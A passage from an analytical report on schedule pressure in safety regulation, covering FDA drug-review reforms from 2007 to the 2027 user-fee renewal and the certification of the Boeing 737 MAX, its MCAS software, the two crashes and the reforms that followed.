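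0.10*H* > *B*/12, or *H* > 0.83*B*.

In other words, a problem would have to kill more people than an average drug saves in ten months. If haste explained only half the gap, the figure would rise to 20 months. A problem with a drug for a fatal cancer with no other treatment might not meet that condition, because so many people would die during a month's delay. A problem with a new painkiller like Vioxx would meet it easily, because patients could take older drugs for that month.

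## Changes to drug review since 2007

After the withdrawal of Vioxx, Congress strengthened the FDA's powers over drugs already on sale by passing the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007. In 2012, the FDA and the drug industry agreed to give reviewers two more months for most new drugs. Neither change removed the demand for speed, and in 2025 the FDA introduced vouchers for much faster reviews.

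### Powers over drugs already on sale

Before 2007, the FDA could ask a company to promise a further study when it approved a drug, but it usually had little means of enforcing the promise. Its main option was to withdraw the approval, which would also have taken the drug away from patients who needed it. The 2007 Act lets the agency order a study or clinical trial, either at approval or later if new safety information emerges. The study must concern a serious risk, and the FDA must first conclude that side-effect reports and its own monitoring would not be enough to assess that risk.

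The FDA can also order a change to a drug's label. The company has 30 days to propose new wording or explain why the label should not change. The two sides then have up to 30 days to discuss the response before the agency can issue an order. Without extensions, the process takes about three months. For Vioxx, when the FDA could only negotiate, 14 months passed between the advisory committee's meeting and the new label.

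For drugs with especially serious risks, the Act lets the FDA require a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy. Before the Act, the agency relied on plans that companies adopted voluntarily. A required plan may be as simple as a leaflet for patients, or it may limit who can prescribe the drug and under what conditions. Under the plan for isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes severe birth defects, patients who could become pregnant must take pregnancy tests before they can get the drug. A company that breaks the new rules on studies, labels or risk plans faces fines of up to $250,000 at first and up to $10 million if the violation continues, which are small amounts compared with the sales of a successful drug.

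The Act also required the FDA to build a system that searches for harm instead of waiting for doctors to report it. This system, Sentinel, analyzes insurance claims and medical records covering many millions of people. Sentinel is most useful when a drug's side effect is also a common illness. At the heart attack rates in the VIGOR trial, about 0.5 percent on Vioxx and 0.1 percent on naproxen, a doctor with 50 patients on Vioxx would probably see no heart attacks. Among 10,000 patients on each drug, there would be about 50 heart attacks in the Vioxx group and 10 in the naproxen group. Outside a trial, though, the two groups may differ in age or health, so a difference in heart attack rates does not prove that the drug caused it.

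Drug companies' fees now help pay for this work. Under the 2002 renewal, the FDA could spend the fees on it only during a drug's first two or three years on sale. The FDA's *PDUFA Reauthorization Performance Goals and Procedures Fiscal Years 2008 Through 2012* committed fee money to buying access to health databases and hiring epidemiologists and programmers.

These powers make it easier to correct a mistaken approval, but they may also make officials more willing to approve a drug they have doubts about. An official with an unanswered safety question and a deadline next week can approve the drug and order a study. This can be sensible if the drug is valuable and the study is quick, but patients bear the risk until the results arrive.

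Many of these studies take years to complete. In 2017 Steven Woloshin and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* on 614 post-approval studies dating from 2009 and 2010. After five to six years, companies had completed just over half and had not started about a fifth. An unfinished study may still be on schedule, since some trials must follow patients for years, but one that has not begun after five years has given doctors no information about the risk.

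In December 2022, Congress addressed part of this problem by allowing the FDA to require that the trial meant to confirm a drug's benefit be under way before the agency grants accelerated approval. Recruiting patients is easier before approval because they cannot yet get the drug from their own doctors.

### The redesigned clock

Until 2012, the FDA's 60-day completeness check counted toward the review time. The FDA's *PDUFA Reauthorization Performance Goals and Procedures Fiscal Years 2013 Through 2017* started the review clock after that check for drugs with new active ingredients and for new biological products. The limits stayed at ten and six months, but reviewers gained about two months, much as the Inspector General had suggested in 2003.

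The new rules also required the FDA to discuss problems with the company earlier. Around the middle of the review, the agency's staff call the company to describe any significant problems and major safety concerns. They meet with the company late in the review, generally at least three months before the deadline for a standard drug, or two months for a priority drug. The official who will sign the decision is expected to attend. Reviewers should have finished their main assessments by then, which leaves time to deal with a serious problem. The FDA also aims to finish its inspections about two months before the deadline.

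Suppose the FDA receives an application for a new standard drug on 15 January 2013, and the company submits a major new analysis of a safety trial on 20 October.

| Step | Old clock | New clock |
|---|---|---|
| FDA receives the application | 15 January 2013 | 15 January 2013 |
| Completeness check ends | 16 March | 16 March |
| FDA writes to the company about early concerns | by 30 March | by 30 March |
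| Late-cycle meeting | not required | by about 16 October |
| Inspections finished | no fixed target | 15 November |
| Decision due | 15 November 2013 | 16 January 2014 |
| Decision due after the new analysis | 15 February 2014 | 16 April 2014 |

For a priority drug, the original deadline would move from 15 July to 16 September 2013. Reviewers would have about a third more time from the day the application arrived, compared with a fifth more for the standard drug.

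The three-month extension gives officials an alternative to approving or refusing a drug on the due date. FDA's *PDUFA Reauthorization Performance Goals and Procedures Fiscal Years 2023 Through 2027* allows one extension per round of review, which a major submission can trigger at any point. The agency is supposed to grant it only if the new information could lead to approval in that round, except in rare circumstances. Reviewers therefore cannot use the extension just to spend another month thinking about the existing data.

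### What the extra time achieved

The FDA hired a consulting firm to evaluate the new system. Eastern Research Group's *Assessment of the Program for Enhanced Review Transparency and Communication* (2016) compared applications from the last five years of the old clock with those that the FDA received and decided between October 2012 and June 2016. FDA's *Assessment of the Program for Enhanced Review Transparency and Communication* (2017), a presentation of the findings, gives these results:

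| Measure | Old clock | New clock |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 219 | 171 |
| Approved in the first round | 54.8% | 79.5% |
| Approved in the first round, priority | 71.8% | 90.1% |
| Approved in the first round, standard | 45.4% | 70.0% |
| Median time to first decision, priority | 6.0 months | 7.9 months |
| Median time to first decision, standard | 10.0 months | 12.0 months |
| Reviews extended for a major submission | 26.0% | 22.8% |

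The rise in first-round approvals is too large to be a matter of chance. Priority drugs made up more of the second group, but this explains little of the rise. If the old group had kept its own mix of drugs but had the new approval rates, the FDA would have approved

(78 × 0.901 + 141 × 0.700) / 219 = 77%

in the first round, still 22 percentage points more than it did.

Extensions do not explain the rise in the approval rate either. Pink Sheet's *User Fee Extensions Are Key To CDER's First Cycle Review Success* argued that the FDA was extending reviews where it would once have refused a drug. The approval rate for applications with an extension did rise from 60 to 90 percent, but the rate for those without one also rose, from 53 to 77 percent.

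Better applications may have contributed. Eastern Research Group warned that the FDA does not control the quality of the applications it receives, so the approval rate cannot measure the quality of its reviews. The comparison also slightly favors the new clock because it counted applications from late 2015 only if the FDA had decided on them by June 2016, and the agency tends to act early on drugs it will approve.

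The FDA cited safety in about 51 refusals of standard drugs under the old review clock and 10 under the new one, a fall from 36 percent to 11 percent of all standard applications. The extra time may have let companies answer safety questions before the deadline, as the FDA intended, and reviewers may also have become easier to satisfy. The distinction matters for patients' safety, but the evaluation did not follow the drugs after approval, so it cannot separate these explanations.

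The later history of the older drugs slightly favors the first one. The FDA eventually approved 82.6 percent of them, including about six in ten of those it did not approve in the first round. Many of the additional first-round approvals were therefore probably drugs that would have been approved anyway after a second or third attempt.

The first-round approval rate has since fallen for priority drugs. The FDA reported preliminary rates of 76 percent for priority applications and 68 percent for standard ones filed in fiscal year 2024. These figures may cover a wider range of products than the earlier evaluation.

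The new system also had drawbacks. Preparing for the additional meetings took time away from reviews. Reviewers coped, but warned that further duties could make their work less thorough or cause them to miss deadlines. The FDA also met its target for completing inspections on only 46 percent of applications. In the other cases, the company had less than the intended two months to fix any problems at its factory, or no time at all.

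### From breakthrough drugs to priority vouchers

While the FDA was adding two months to its deadlines, it was also trying to approve its most promising drugs well before them. "Fast track" status, which dates from 1997, lets a company send in parts of its application early. In 2012 Congress added a "breakthrough therapy" designation for drugs that show a substantial improvement over existing treatments in early tests. Senior FDA staff then help the company plan its trials. In the evaluation, breakthrough drugs approved in the first round took a median of 6.3 months, while the deadline for a priority drug was about eight.

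A short review of this kind is not necessarily rushed. FDA teams tended to aim for an early decision when a drug met a compelling need and its evidence had no major gaps, and they could return to the normal timetable if a problem appeared. Some reviewers feared that the new fixed meetings would delay these drugs, so in 2014 the FDA made the meetings more flexible.

In June 2025, Commissioner Marty Makary launched the Commissioner's National Priority Vouchers, with a much tighter target for review times. According to McGovern, the program aimed to cut reviews from 10–12 months to one or two months. A drug could qualify by responding to a public health crisis, offering an innovative treatment, meeting a large unmet need, bringing manufacturing to the United States or being more affordable. The last two criteria have little to do with how difficult a drug is to review.

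By 12 November 2026 the FDA had awarded vouchers to 22 drugs and approved 12 of them, several at least eight months sooner than it otherwise would have. The approved products include a gene therapy for inherited deafness, a weight-loss pill and a cholesterol pill. They also include Casgevy, a gene-editing treatment the FDA first approved in 2023, and a higher dose of the weight-loss drug Wegovy. The agency already knew a lot about Casgevy and Wegovy, so reviewing them quickly was less risky than reviewing a new drug quickly.

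In its defence, the FDA said it had changed the timetable but kept the standard of evidence. Companies could submit their data in stages, so reviewers could start before the application was complete. The review team made its own recommendation, which a council discussed with the agency's leaders, but the FDA center responsible for that type of product still made the final decision.

Peter Stein, the former FDA official who objected to the timeline, was one of several critics. pharmaphorum's *Are Makary's priority review vouchers about to be canned?* (2026) reports complaints that the choice of drugs was opaque and that the program had no basis in statute. Others suggested that political appointees were carrying out reviews, and that companies received vouchers in return for price cuts or investment in American factories. Several speakers criticized the program at a public hearing in June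 2026, according to RAPS's *Stakeholders offer suggestions for improving FDA’s CNPV program*. RAPS's *Industry groups press FDA for transparency, next steps for CNPV program* reports that even industry trade groups wanted more openness and asked the agency to explain how it planned to make the pilot permanent.

If the complaints about political favors are right, officials could find it harder to meet a deadline by refusing a drug. A refusal would embarrass the people in government who had publicly chosen the drug as a national priority, perhaps as part of a deal with its maker.

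It is too early to say whether the vouchers have led to unsafe approvals, and 12 drugs may never be enough to tell. Suppose that 5 percent of drugs normally develop a serious safety problem, and that hurried reviews raise this to 15 percent, roughly the gap in Carpenter's revised figures. The chance that none of the 12 would have a problem is

0.95¹² = 54% with normal reviews, and 0.85¹² = 14% with hurried ones.

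A clean record after ten years would therefore be mildly reassuring, but it could not rule out a threefold increase in risk.

The program has largely stalled since Makary left in May 2026. In November, Reuters cited six sources and internal documents in reporting that the FDA had shelved it. The health department disputes the report and said the FDA was studying the comments from the hearing. The council has stopped working, and one source said companies could still submit applications but the FDA was not moving them forward. Career scientists have taken back control of the timetable for the nine drugs still in the program.

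McGovern counts five drugs that the FDA has approved under the program since Makary's departure, while pharmaphorum reports none. The difference may depend on what counts as an approval under the program, since the council did not vet the two most recent drugs. One of these, the pancreatic cancer drug daraxonrasib, took about as long to approve as a typical breakthrough cancer drug under the FDA's existing procedures.

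In April 2026 the FDA also gave vouchers to three companies developing psychedelic and related drugs for depression and post-traumatic stress disorder. By mid-November it had approved none of these drugs. This alone does not show a delay, because a voucher can speed up a review only after the company has applied.

### The renewal due in 2027

The current user-fee law expires on 30 September 2027. The FDA and the industry have negotiated terms for the following five years, and the agency published them in August 2026. Akin Gump's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* (2026) explains that the FDA took public comments until 16 October and must send its final recommendations to Congress by 15 January 2027.

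The proposed review deadlines are the same as the current ones, according to RAPS. The main change to timing concerns factory inspections. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026), the FDA would warn a company when an inspection had found problems that might lead to a refusal. The company could then meet the agency to discuss its repairs, and the FDA could extend the deadline once, by three months. This would help with the late inspections that the 2016 evaluation found, because officials would no longer have to choose between refusing a good drug and accepting an unfinished repair.

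The agreement would also pay for another outside assessment of first-round reviews, with the final version due by March 2032. The assessment's stated purpose is to reduce avoidable refusals, missed deadlines and extensions. These matter to companies and to patients waiting for a drug, but they do not measure whether approved drugs turn out to be safe. An assessment that also compared later warnings and withdrawals could help settle what the 2016 evaluation left open. At an April meeting with the FDA (2026), consumer groups raised concerns about public health outcomes and asked for independent researchers to have access to data.

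The proposal would keep funding Sentinel and reserve money to restore the review staff to its fiscal year 2025 level. It would also cut the program's base revenue by about $48 million, mostly through administrative savings. If those savings do not occur, reviewers could have the same deadlines with less support.

Congress can change these terms, and Democrats will control both houses when the recommendations arrive. But lawmakers also face a deadline, because the FDA will lose its authority to collect the fees if they do not act by the end of September 2027. Industry fees of all kinds provided 35 percent of the agency's budget in fiscal year 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA)*, so a long dispute over stronger safety terms could put reviewers' jobs at risk.

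## The certification of the Boeing 737 MAX, 2010 to 2019

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea off Indonesia, and on 10 March 2019 another crashed in Ethiopia. The two crashes killed all 346 people on board. On both flights a faulty sensor triggered software that repeatedly pushed the nose down, and Boeing had left that software out of the pilots' manual. The FAA had certified the aircraft in March 2017, relying on Boeing employees to do most of the certification work on its behalf.

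### New engines for an old design

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its popular single-aisle jet with new engines that were expected to burn about 15 percent less fuel. Boeing had been considering a completely new aircraft to replace the 737, which dates from the 1960s, but designing one would have taken several years longer than fitting new engines to the 737. In July 2011 American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, ordered 260 Airbus jets. It also agreed to buy a 737 with new engines, which Boeing had not yet decided to build. Boeing approved that aircraft, the 737 MAX, the following month.

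Updating the 737 also simplified certification. Boeing could apply to amend the 737's existing type certificate, so the FAA would examine only the parts that had changed and anything those changes affected. *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, notes that the MAX had to meet a mixture of rules, some dating from 1967. Boeing also obtained an exception from a modern requirement for crew alerts, arguing that a system to help pilots prioritize several warnings at once would be impractical and expensive to install. Such systems had been common on new designs since 1982.

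Boeing applied for the amended certificate in January 2012, according to a timeline by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (2020). The Democratic staff of the House Transportation Committee found that managers kept a clock in a conference room that counted down to the aircraft's first power-up and first flight. The head of the program called it an "excitement generator" but acknowledged that it also reminded staff of the schedule. In 2012, to save money, Boeing cut 2,000 hours from the tests that check whether a change to the aircraft's electronics has broken something that used to work. It is unclear whether those hours would have exposed the fault that caused the crashes.

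### Keeping pilots out of the simulator

Pilots who already flew the previous 737 would need training on the differences before flying the MAX, and Boeing wanted the FAA to require only a computer course. A simulator requirement would make the MAX less attractive to airlines, because they would have to take pilots off flights and find simulators for them. In December 2011 Boeing signed a contract with Southwest Airlines that promised a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest later had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing $200 million to $391 million on this contract alone.

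The MAX's chief engineer told House investigators that avoiding simulator training was a "design objective". In 2013 managers rejected an engineer's proposal for a backup measure of airspeed, partly because it might have led to a simulator requirement. That June, Boeing employees discussed how to describe MCAS, the new flight-control software. The minutes record a concern that if they emphasized it as a new function, "there may be a greater certification and training impact". They decided to present it as an addition to an existing system, and a Boeing engineer who represented the FAA agreed. This is unusually direct evidence that a commercial goal shaped what Boeing told the regulator.

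On 30 March 2016 Boeing managers approved a much more powerful version of MCAS. Hours later Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, asked the FAA to let the company leave MCAS out of the flight crew manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. House Transportation Committee staff could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request. Forkner's later messages suggest that he did not learn how the new version behaved until that November. An email published by the committee shows that in January 2017 he still asked the FAA to delete MCAS from a draft of its training report. In 2022 a federal jury acquitted him of fraud charges over what he had told the FAA.

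The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that omitting MCAS from the manual left the FAA's training board unable to assess what pilots needed to learn about it. In August 2016 the FAA provisionally approved computer training that it expected to take about two hours, though Boeing had planned for as many as 16 hours. Some foreign airlines still asked about simulator sessions, and Forkner talked at least one out of them.

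### Boeing employees acting for the FAA

US law allows the FAA to delegate certification work to qualified private individuals, and most aviation regulators do something similar. The FAA once relied mainly on individual engineers it appointed. Under an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which Boeing received in 2009, the FAA authorizes the company instead. Boeing chooses, pays and manages the employees who represent the FAA. They check a test or safety analysis against the FAA's rules and, if it complies, approve it on the agency's behalf. The FAA audits their work and decides which approvals to keep for itself.

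*Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight* (Gates, 2021) reports that Boeing's ODA had about 1,500 employees. The FAA office that supervised them had a staff of 47, including 25 engineers and technical project managers. It also had to examine whatever the FAA had not delegated. The Joint Authorities Technical Review thought a shortage of resources might have left too few FAA specialists on the MAX, and found that some of the office's engineers had limited knowledge of important parts of the aircraft.

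The certification work consisted of 93 plans, of which the FAA initially kept 58 and delegated 35. It kept the flight controls, including MCAS, for several years before delegating them to Boeing. These figures come from the *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020) by the Special Committee to Review the FAA's Aircraft Certification Process, a panel of five experts that the Secretary of Transportation appointed after the crashes. The FAA delegated more of the work as it became more confident in the design, and Boeing's representatives ended up making a large share of the findings.

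Delegation gives the regulator access to people who know the aircraft well, but those people depend on the manufacturer for their pay and careers. Some also have conflicting duties. One whistleblower told the Senate Commerce Committee that he had to both prepare General Electric engines for a test and conduct the test for the FAA.

In 2016, during the MAX's certification, Boeing surveyed its FAA representatives. Of those who responded, 39 percent perceived "undue pressure" and 29 percent worried about what would happen if they reported it. The survey covered Boeing's representatives generally, not just those working on the MAX. As in the survey of FDA reviewers, unhappy people may also have been more likely to reply. If only half had responded and none of the others felt any pressure, the true share would have been about 20 percent, which is still high for a job that depends on independent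 judgement.

Other evidence links the pressure to deadlines. Gates reported that the Inspector General cited documented cases in which Boeing managers pushed for a quick finding of compliance without leaving enough time for a review. The Inspector General also found a culture at the FAA's own oversight office "driven by the demand to meet certification schedules". The Joint Authorities Technical Review also heard of undue pressure on Boeing representatives who worked on the MAX. In November 2018 the FAA took formal action against Boeing over pressure at several of its sites, according to FlyerTalk's *DOT Inspector General Report Highlights 737 MAX Problems*. These findings show that schedule pressure reached reviewers at both Boeing and the FAA, but they do not link it to a particular decision about MCAS.

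### How MCAS worked

The MAX's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s, so Boeing mounted them farther forward and higher up. When the nose was already high, the engine housings produced extra lift that tended to raise it further. Pilots would then have felt less resistance from the controls as the aircraft approached a stall, when FAA rules require the controls to give a clear feel. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, to address this.

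A small vane on the side of the aircraft measures the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the vane showed too high an angle while a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS turned the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. Pilots could reverse the movement with switches on their control columns. But if the vane still showed a high angle five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS activated again.

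Boeing first designed MCAS for steep turns at high speed, which airline pilots rarely make. It could move the stabilizer by up to 0.6 degrees, and it activated only when both the angle of attack and the g-force were high. Flight tests then showed that the MAX also handled poorly near a stall at low speed. The stabilizer has to move farther at low speed to have the same effect, so in March 2016 Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. It also removed the g-force condition, because a slow approach to a stall does not produce a strong g-force. The aircraft had an angle-of-attack vane on each side, but MCAS used only one at a time, so a false reading from that vane could now activate MCAS in ordinary flight.

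Several Boeing engineers noticed parts of the problem. In 2015 one of the company's FAA representatives asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single vane. After a test flight in June 2016, a representative raised concerns about faulty readings, but Boeing's test pilots and other colleagues discounted them. Another engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague didn't think it was, but added that a pilot "could fight the MCAS input" and end up with the stabilizer far out of position, which is close to what happened in both crashes.

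### Four seconds or ten

Boeing and the FAA expected an MCAS failure to look like a "runaway stabilizer", an emergency for which pilots already had a checklist. They would recognize it and flip two switches that cut the power to the stabilizer's motor. FAA guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. At low speed MCAS moved the stabilizer by about 0.27 degrees per second, so in that time it would move

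4 × 0.27 ≈ 1.1 degrees.

MCAS would move the stabilizer the full 2.5 degrees in a little more than nine seconds. In a simulator in November 2012, more than three years before Boeing made MCAS stronger, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and judged the result "catastrophic". A test pilot expecting a failure should react faster than an airline crew taken by surprise, although one slow response does not show how long an average pilot would take.

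The assumed reaction time mattered because it affected how reliable the system had to be. FAA guidance sets a limit on how often a failure may occur, depending on how bad its effects would be:

| Severity of the failure | Highest acceptable rate |
|---|---|
| Major | 1 in 100,000 flight hours |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million flight hours |
| Catastrophic | 1 in a billion flight hours |

Boeing classed an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as major because it assumed that pilots would control it. A fleet of 400 aircraft, each flying eight hours a day, would fly about 1.2 million hours a year. It could have about 12 such activations a year at the highest rate allowed for a major failure, but fewer than one every 800 years at the highest rate allowed for a catastrophic one. If Boeing had based its classification on the ten-second result, it could not have let MCAS depend on a single vane,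 because the rules do not allow a single fault to cause a catastrophic failure.

When Boeing redesigned MCAS, it did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if one or more parts failed. The chief engineer who approved the change later said he had not known that MCAS used a single vane, that it could activate repeatedly or that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond. Boeing listed the slow response in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. At least four Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew of it, but the House Transportation Committee staff found no evidence that any of them told the agency. The staff also acknowledged that the rules did not require Boeing to share it.

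### Two crashes in five months

The day before the first crash, a mechanic for the Indonesian airline Lion Air fitted a refurbished vane to one of its MAX jets. The vane gave false readings on the next flight, and MCAS pushed the nose down. A third pilot riding in the cockpit recognized the problem, and the crew used the switches to cut the motor's power. They landed safely in Jakarta, but the captain did not mention the switches in the maintenance entry. The next morning the aircraft took off as flight 610 with a different crew. MCAS activated more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed 13 minutes after takeoff, killing 189 people.

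An alert that the two vanes disagreed might have helped, but it did not work on more than 80 percent of MAX jets, including Lion Air's. Boeing had known this since August 2017 but planned to wait until 2020 to fix the alert, so that it could include the repair in the software for a new model. One of its FAA representatives had agreed to the delay.

In November 2018 Boeing and the FAA told pilots how to respond to a runaway stabilizer, but neither named MCAS in its advisory. The FAA had mentioned MCAS in a draft but removed the reference. Boeing described the system to airlines a few days later, after they asked about it. In December the FAA estimated that without a repair, the MAX could have 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, killing more than 2,900 people. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

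On 10 March 2019 an angle-of-attack vane failed on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 shortly after take-off. The pilots cut power to the stabilizer motor, as the FAA had advised, but could not move the stabilizer back by hand at that speed. They appear to have restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did on 13 March.

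The FAA justified its decision not to act sooner by saying that it lacked the data to ground the fleet. Pilots now had instructions, and a repair was on the way. But the crash record alone suggested a serious risk. The MAX had flown for 17 months before its first fatal crash. If crashes continued at that rate, the chance of another within the following 4.3 months would have been

1 − exp(−4.3/17) ≈ 22%.

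One crash is a poor basis for estimating a crash rate, and the new instructions might have reduced the danger, but the growing fleet made another crash more likely. By the FAA's own estimate, the design was unsafe without a repair, so the agency had a good reason to ground the aircraft until it was repaired. The FAA had required Boeing to show that the MAX was safe before certifying it, but kept it in service while waiting for proof that it was dangerous.

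### How the investigations differ

The House Transportation Committee staff put "production pressures" first among the five themes of their report, ahead of faulty assumptions, concealment, representatives with conflicts of interest, and Boeing's influence over the FAA. One party's staff wrote the report, but it draws on about 600,000 pages of records and two dozen interviews. Many of its most damaging details come from documents that Boeing employees wrote years before the crashes.

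The special committee was much milder in its conclusions, finding the certification system effective and warning that dismantling delegation could make flying less safe. It noted that the US airline fatality rate had fallen from 80.9 per 100 million passengers in 1996 to 0.6 in 2019. That record is a good argument against abolishing a system that most regulators use, but it doesn't show that delegation caused the improvement or worked well for the MAX.

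The panel's method also limits what it can say about pressure inside Boeing. Its mandate was to improve the process, "not find fault". In MarketBeat's *Group finds aircraft approval process safe despite crashes* (2020), one of the panel's leaders said that reading Boeing's emails was outside its remit. The panel therefore did not examine some of the best evidence of how the company's commercial goals affected certification.

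Its experts said that a new type certificate would not have made the MAX safer. They may have been right about MCAS, since the FAA was already reviewing it as part of a changed system. But Boeing obtained the exception on crew alerts because it was amending an old certificate. Under a new one, Boeing would have found it much harder to avoid installing a modern alerting system. The House staff thought such a system might have reduced the pilots' confusion in both crashes.

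The investigators broadly agreed that Boeing and the FAA had followed the certification process. House Republicans also stressed this in *Ranking members Graves & Graves statement* (Air Freight News, 2020), and blamed assumptions that had turned out to be wrong. But the Democratic staff argued that if an aircraft could comply with the rules and still crash twice in five months, the rules were inadequate. The Department of Transportation OIG similarly found in 2021 that weaknesses in the process had led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS, and that Boeing's representatives were not independent enough.

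The Joint Authorities Technical Review gives the most convincing account of delegation. It concluded that delegating many approvals can be safe if the regulator stays sufficiently involved. On the MAX, the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate. This weakens the special committee's point that the FAA had kept responsibility for the flight controls for years. The agency relied on Boeing to identify which changes were significant, so FAA engineers could be responsible for a system without knowing how dangerous it had become.

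The goal of avoiding simulator training is the pressure on Boeing most clearly linked to the crashes. It gave employees a reason to play down MCAS, and doing so reduced the FAA's scrutiny of the system and pilots' knowledge of it. Both the goal and the tight schedule came from competition with Airbus, but the goal concerned cost more than time. There is less evidence that a deadline kept Boeing from revising the safety analysis. Engineers may instead have accepted an old assumption about pilots, as NASA's managers had accepted damaged seals and falling foam.

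### Whether more time would have exposed the fault

The FAA took five years to certify the MAX, the short end of its usual five to eight. More than eleven months passed between the redesign of MCAS and the certificate, enough time to reconsider a single system. But Boeing did not send the FAA certification documents on the stronger version of MCAS, according to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020). The agency concentrated on other parts it considered risky, such as the larger engines and modified landing gear, according to Nation Thailand's *Boeing minimized to FAA the importance of flight control system, report finds*.

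After the Lion Air crash, FAA staff re-examined Boeing's safety assessment. They concluded that it did not give an independent reviewer enough information to fully understand how MCAS worked or how it might affect other systems. An extra month to review the same documents would probably have helped little.

With more time, however, FAA engineers could also have asked more questions. Courthouse News reported that the agency's test pilots flew the new version of MCAS in the summer of 2016, but that the engineers responsible for certifying the aircraft did not hear about it. Boeing also mentioned the change in briefings to other FAA staff, while minimizing its importance. A less stretched office might have combined this information. FAA engineers came to understand the system after the agency began asking Boeing detailed questions about it at meetings in January 2019.

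The earlier model of a squeezed review can show how time and information interact. Suppose reviewers learn of the redesign with probability *q*, and can find the fault only if they do. Their chance of finding it within *t* days is then

*q* × (1 − exp(−*t*/60)).

| Chance that reviewers learn of the redesign | Chance of finding the fault in 30 days | Chance in 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8% | 13% |
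| 80% | 31% | 51% |

With these illustrative numbers, doubling the time raises a poorly informed reviewer's chance of finding the problem by five percentage points, while telling reviewers about the change raises it by 23 without any extra time. The model understates the value of time because it leaves out the possibility that a reviewer with more time would discover the redesign on their own. It also assumes that the FAA would have acted on what its engineers found, but the House staff reported that FAA managers had overruled the agency's own specialists on the lightning protection of another Boeing aircraft, the 787.

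## Aviation reforms after the 737 MAX

In December 2020, Congress responded to the two crashes by passing the *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act* (2020). Its main provisions concern what a manufacturer must tell the FAA and how freely the manufacturer's employees can act on the agency's behalf. The Act did not give the FAA a longer review period.

### What the 2020 Act changed

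A manufacturer must now tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the pilots, including how the system might fail. It must also report later design changes that would materially change that information, and describe the system in the flight manual. MCAS would have met this definition regardless of how dangerous Boeing thought it was. Boeing would have had to report the stronger version in 2016, and the FAA could not have agreed to leave MCAS out of the manual.

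A company that knowingly breaks these rules can be fined up to $1 million per violation. The fine alone is a weak deterrent, since Boeing's contract with Southwest put far more money at stake. But the Act also now bars manufacturers from offering customers rebates tied to how much training pilots will need, which addresses the incentive, according to *Division V*, a section-by-section summary from the Office of Senator Cantwell.

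Before the FAA can delegate approval of a feature whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic, it must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will respond to that failure, such as a four-second reaction time. An overloaded FAA office therefore can't save time by delegating the approval before making this check. But the FAA may never apply the rule if it accepts a low severity rating that itself rests on such an assumption, as Boeing's rating of MCAS did.

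Since January 2022, the FAA has had to approve each new employee a manufacturer selects to represent the agency, and it can withdraw that approval at any time. It has 30 days to decide. If it misses that deadline, the candidate is not automatically approved, although the FAA can allow temporary appointments of up to 30 days. The agency also assigns advisers to these representatives, and neither the FAA nor the company may forbid them to talk to each other, so a representative under pressure to sign something by a deadline can consult someone outside the company.

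The Act makes it illegal for a supervisor at an airliner manufacturer to interfere with a representative's work, and the supervisor can be fined personally. Interference includes harassment, threats, and assigning representatives duties that conflict with their work for the FAA, such as preparing a test that they will later judge. Without such a conflict, the behavior must be "blatant or egregious" to count as interference, so the Act may not cover a manager who quietly gives a representative a smaller raise. Representatives must report interference to an office within their own company, which investigates and informs the FAA.

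Two other changes protect people who slow a project down. Employees of aircraft manufacturers and their suppliers gained legal protection against retaliation for reporting safety concerns, similar to what airline employees already had. Congress repealed a law that allowed FAA employees to receive bonuses for meeting certification schedules driven by manufacturers.

The Act kept schedules in certification. If a major milestone misses its agreed deadline, the matter automatically goes to managers at the FAA and the manufacturer. This can stop a reviewer from neglecting a file, but it also moves a dispute away from the engineers who know the system best. If either side later appeals a decision, senior FAA officials must disclose any private contacts with the manufacturer about the appeal.

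### The expert panel's findings

The Act also required an outside panel to review Boeing's safety culture and its employees who act for the FAA. The FAA had to convene the panel within 30 days but did not do so until 1 March 2023, more than two years late. The Act specified 24 members, drawn from unions, airlines, manufacturers, NASA and the FAA, and at least 18 had to endorse each recommendation.

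The panel's report, the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, appeared in February 2024 with 27 findings and 53 recommendations. The panel thought Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation by moving the representatives into a separate organization in 2021. But managers could still punish them through their pay or furlough ranking. The supervisors who set engineers' pay also took part in yearly audits of the engineers' work for the FAA. Some engineers had little contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones.

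Representatives said that after they raised concerns, their managers behaved differently and their assignments changed without their asking. Many Boeing employees did not trust the company's reporting system to keep them anonymous and preferred to tell their managers. But a manager could end up investigating a report from their own part of the company.

The panel also calculated that product safety made up only about 4 percent of executives' annual incentive awards for 2022.

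FAA staff also described cases in which FAA managers had made agreements with Boeing that overruled the agency's oversight team and Boeing's representatives without consulting them. The report does not date these cases, so some may have preceded the Act. Still, they suggest that protecting representatives from Boeing's managers may not be enough, because FAA managers can also overrule the representatives.

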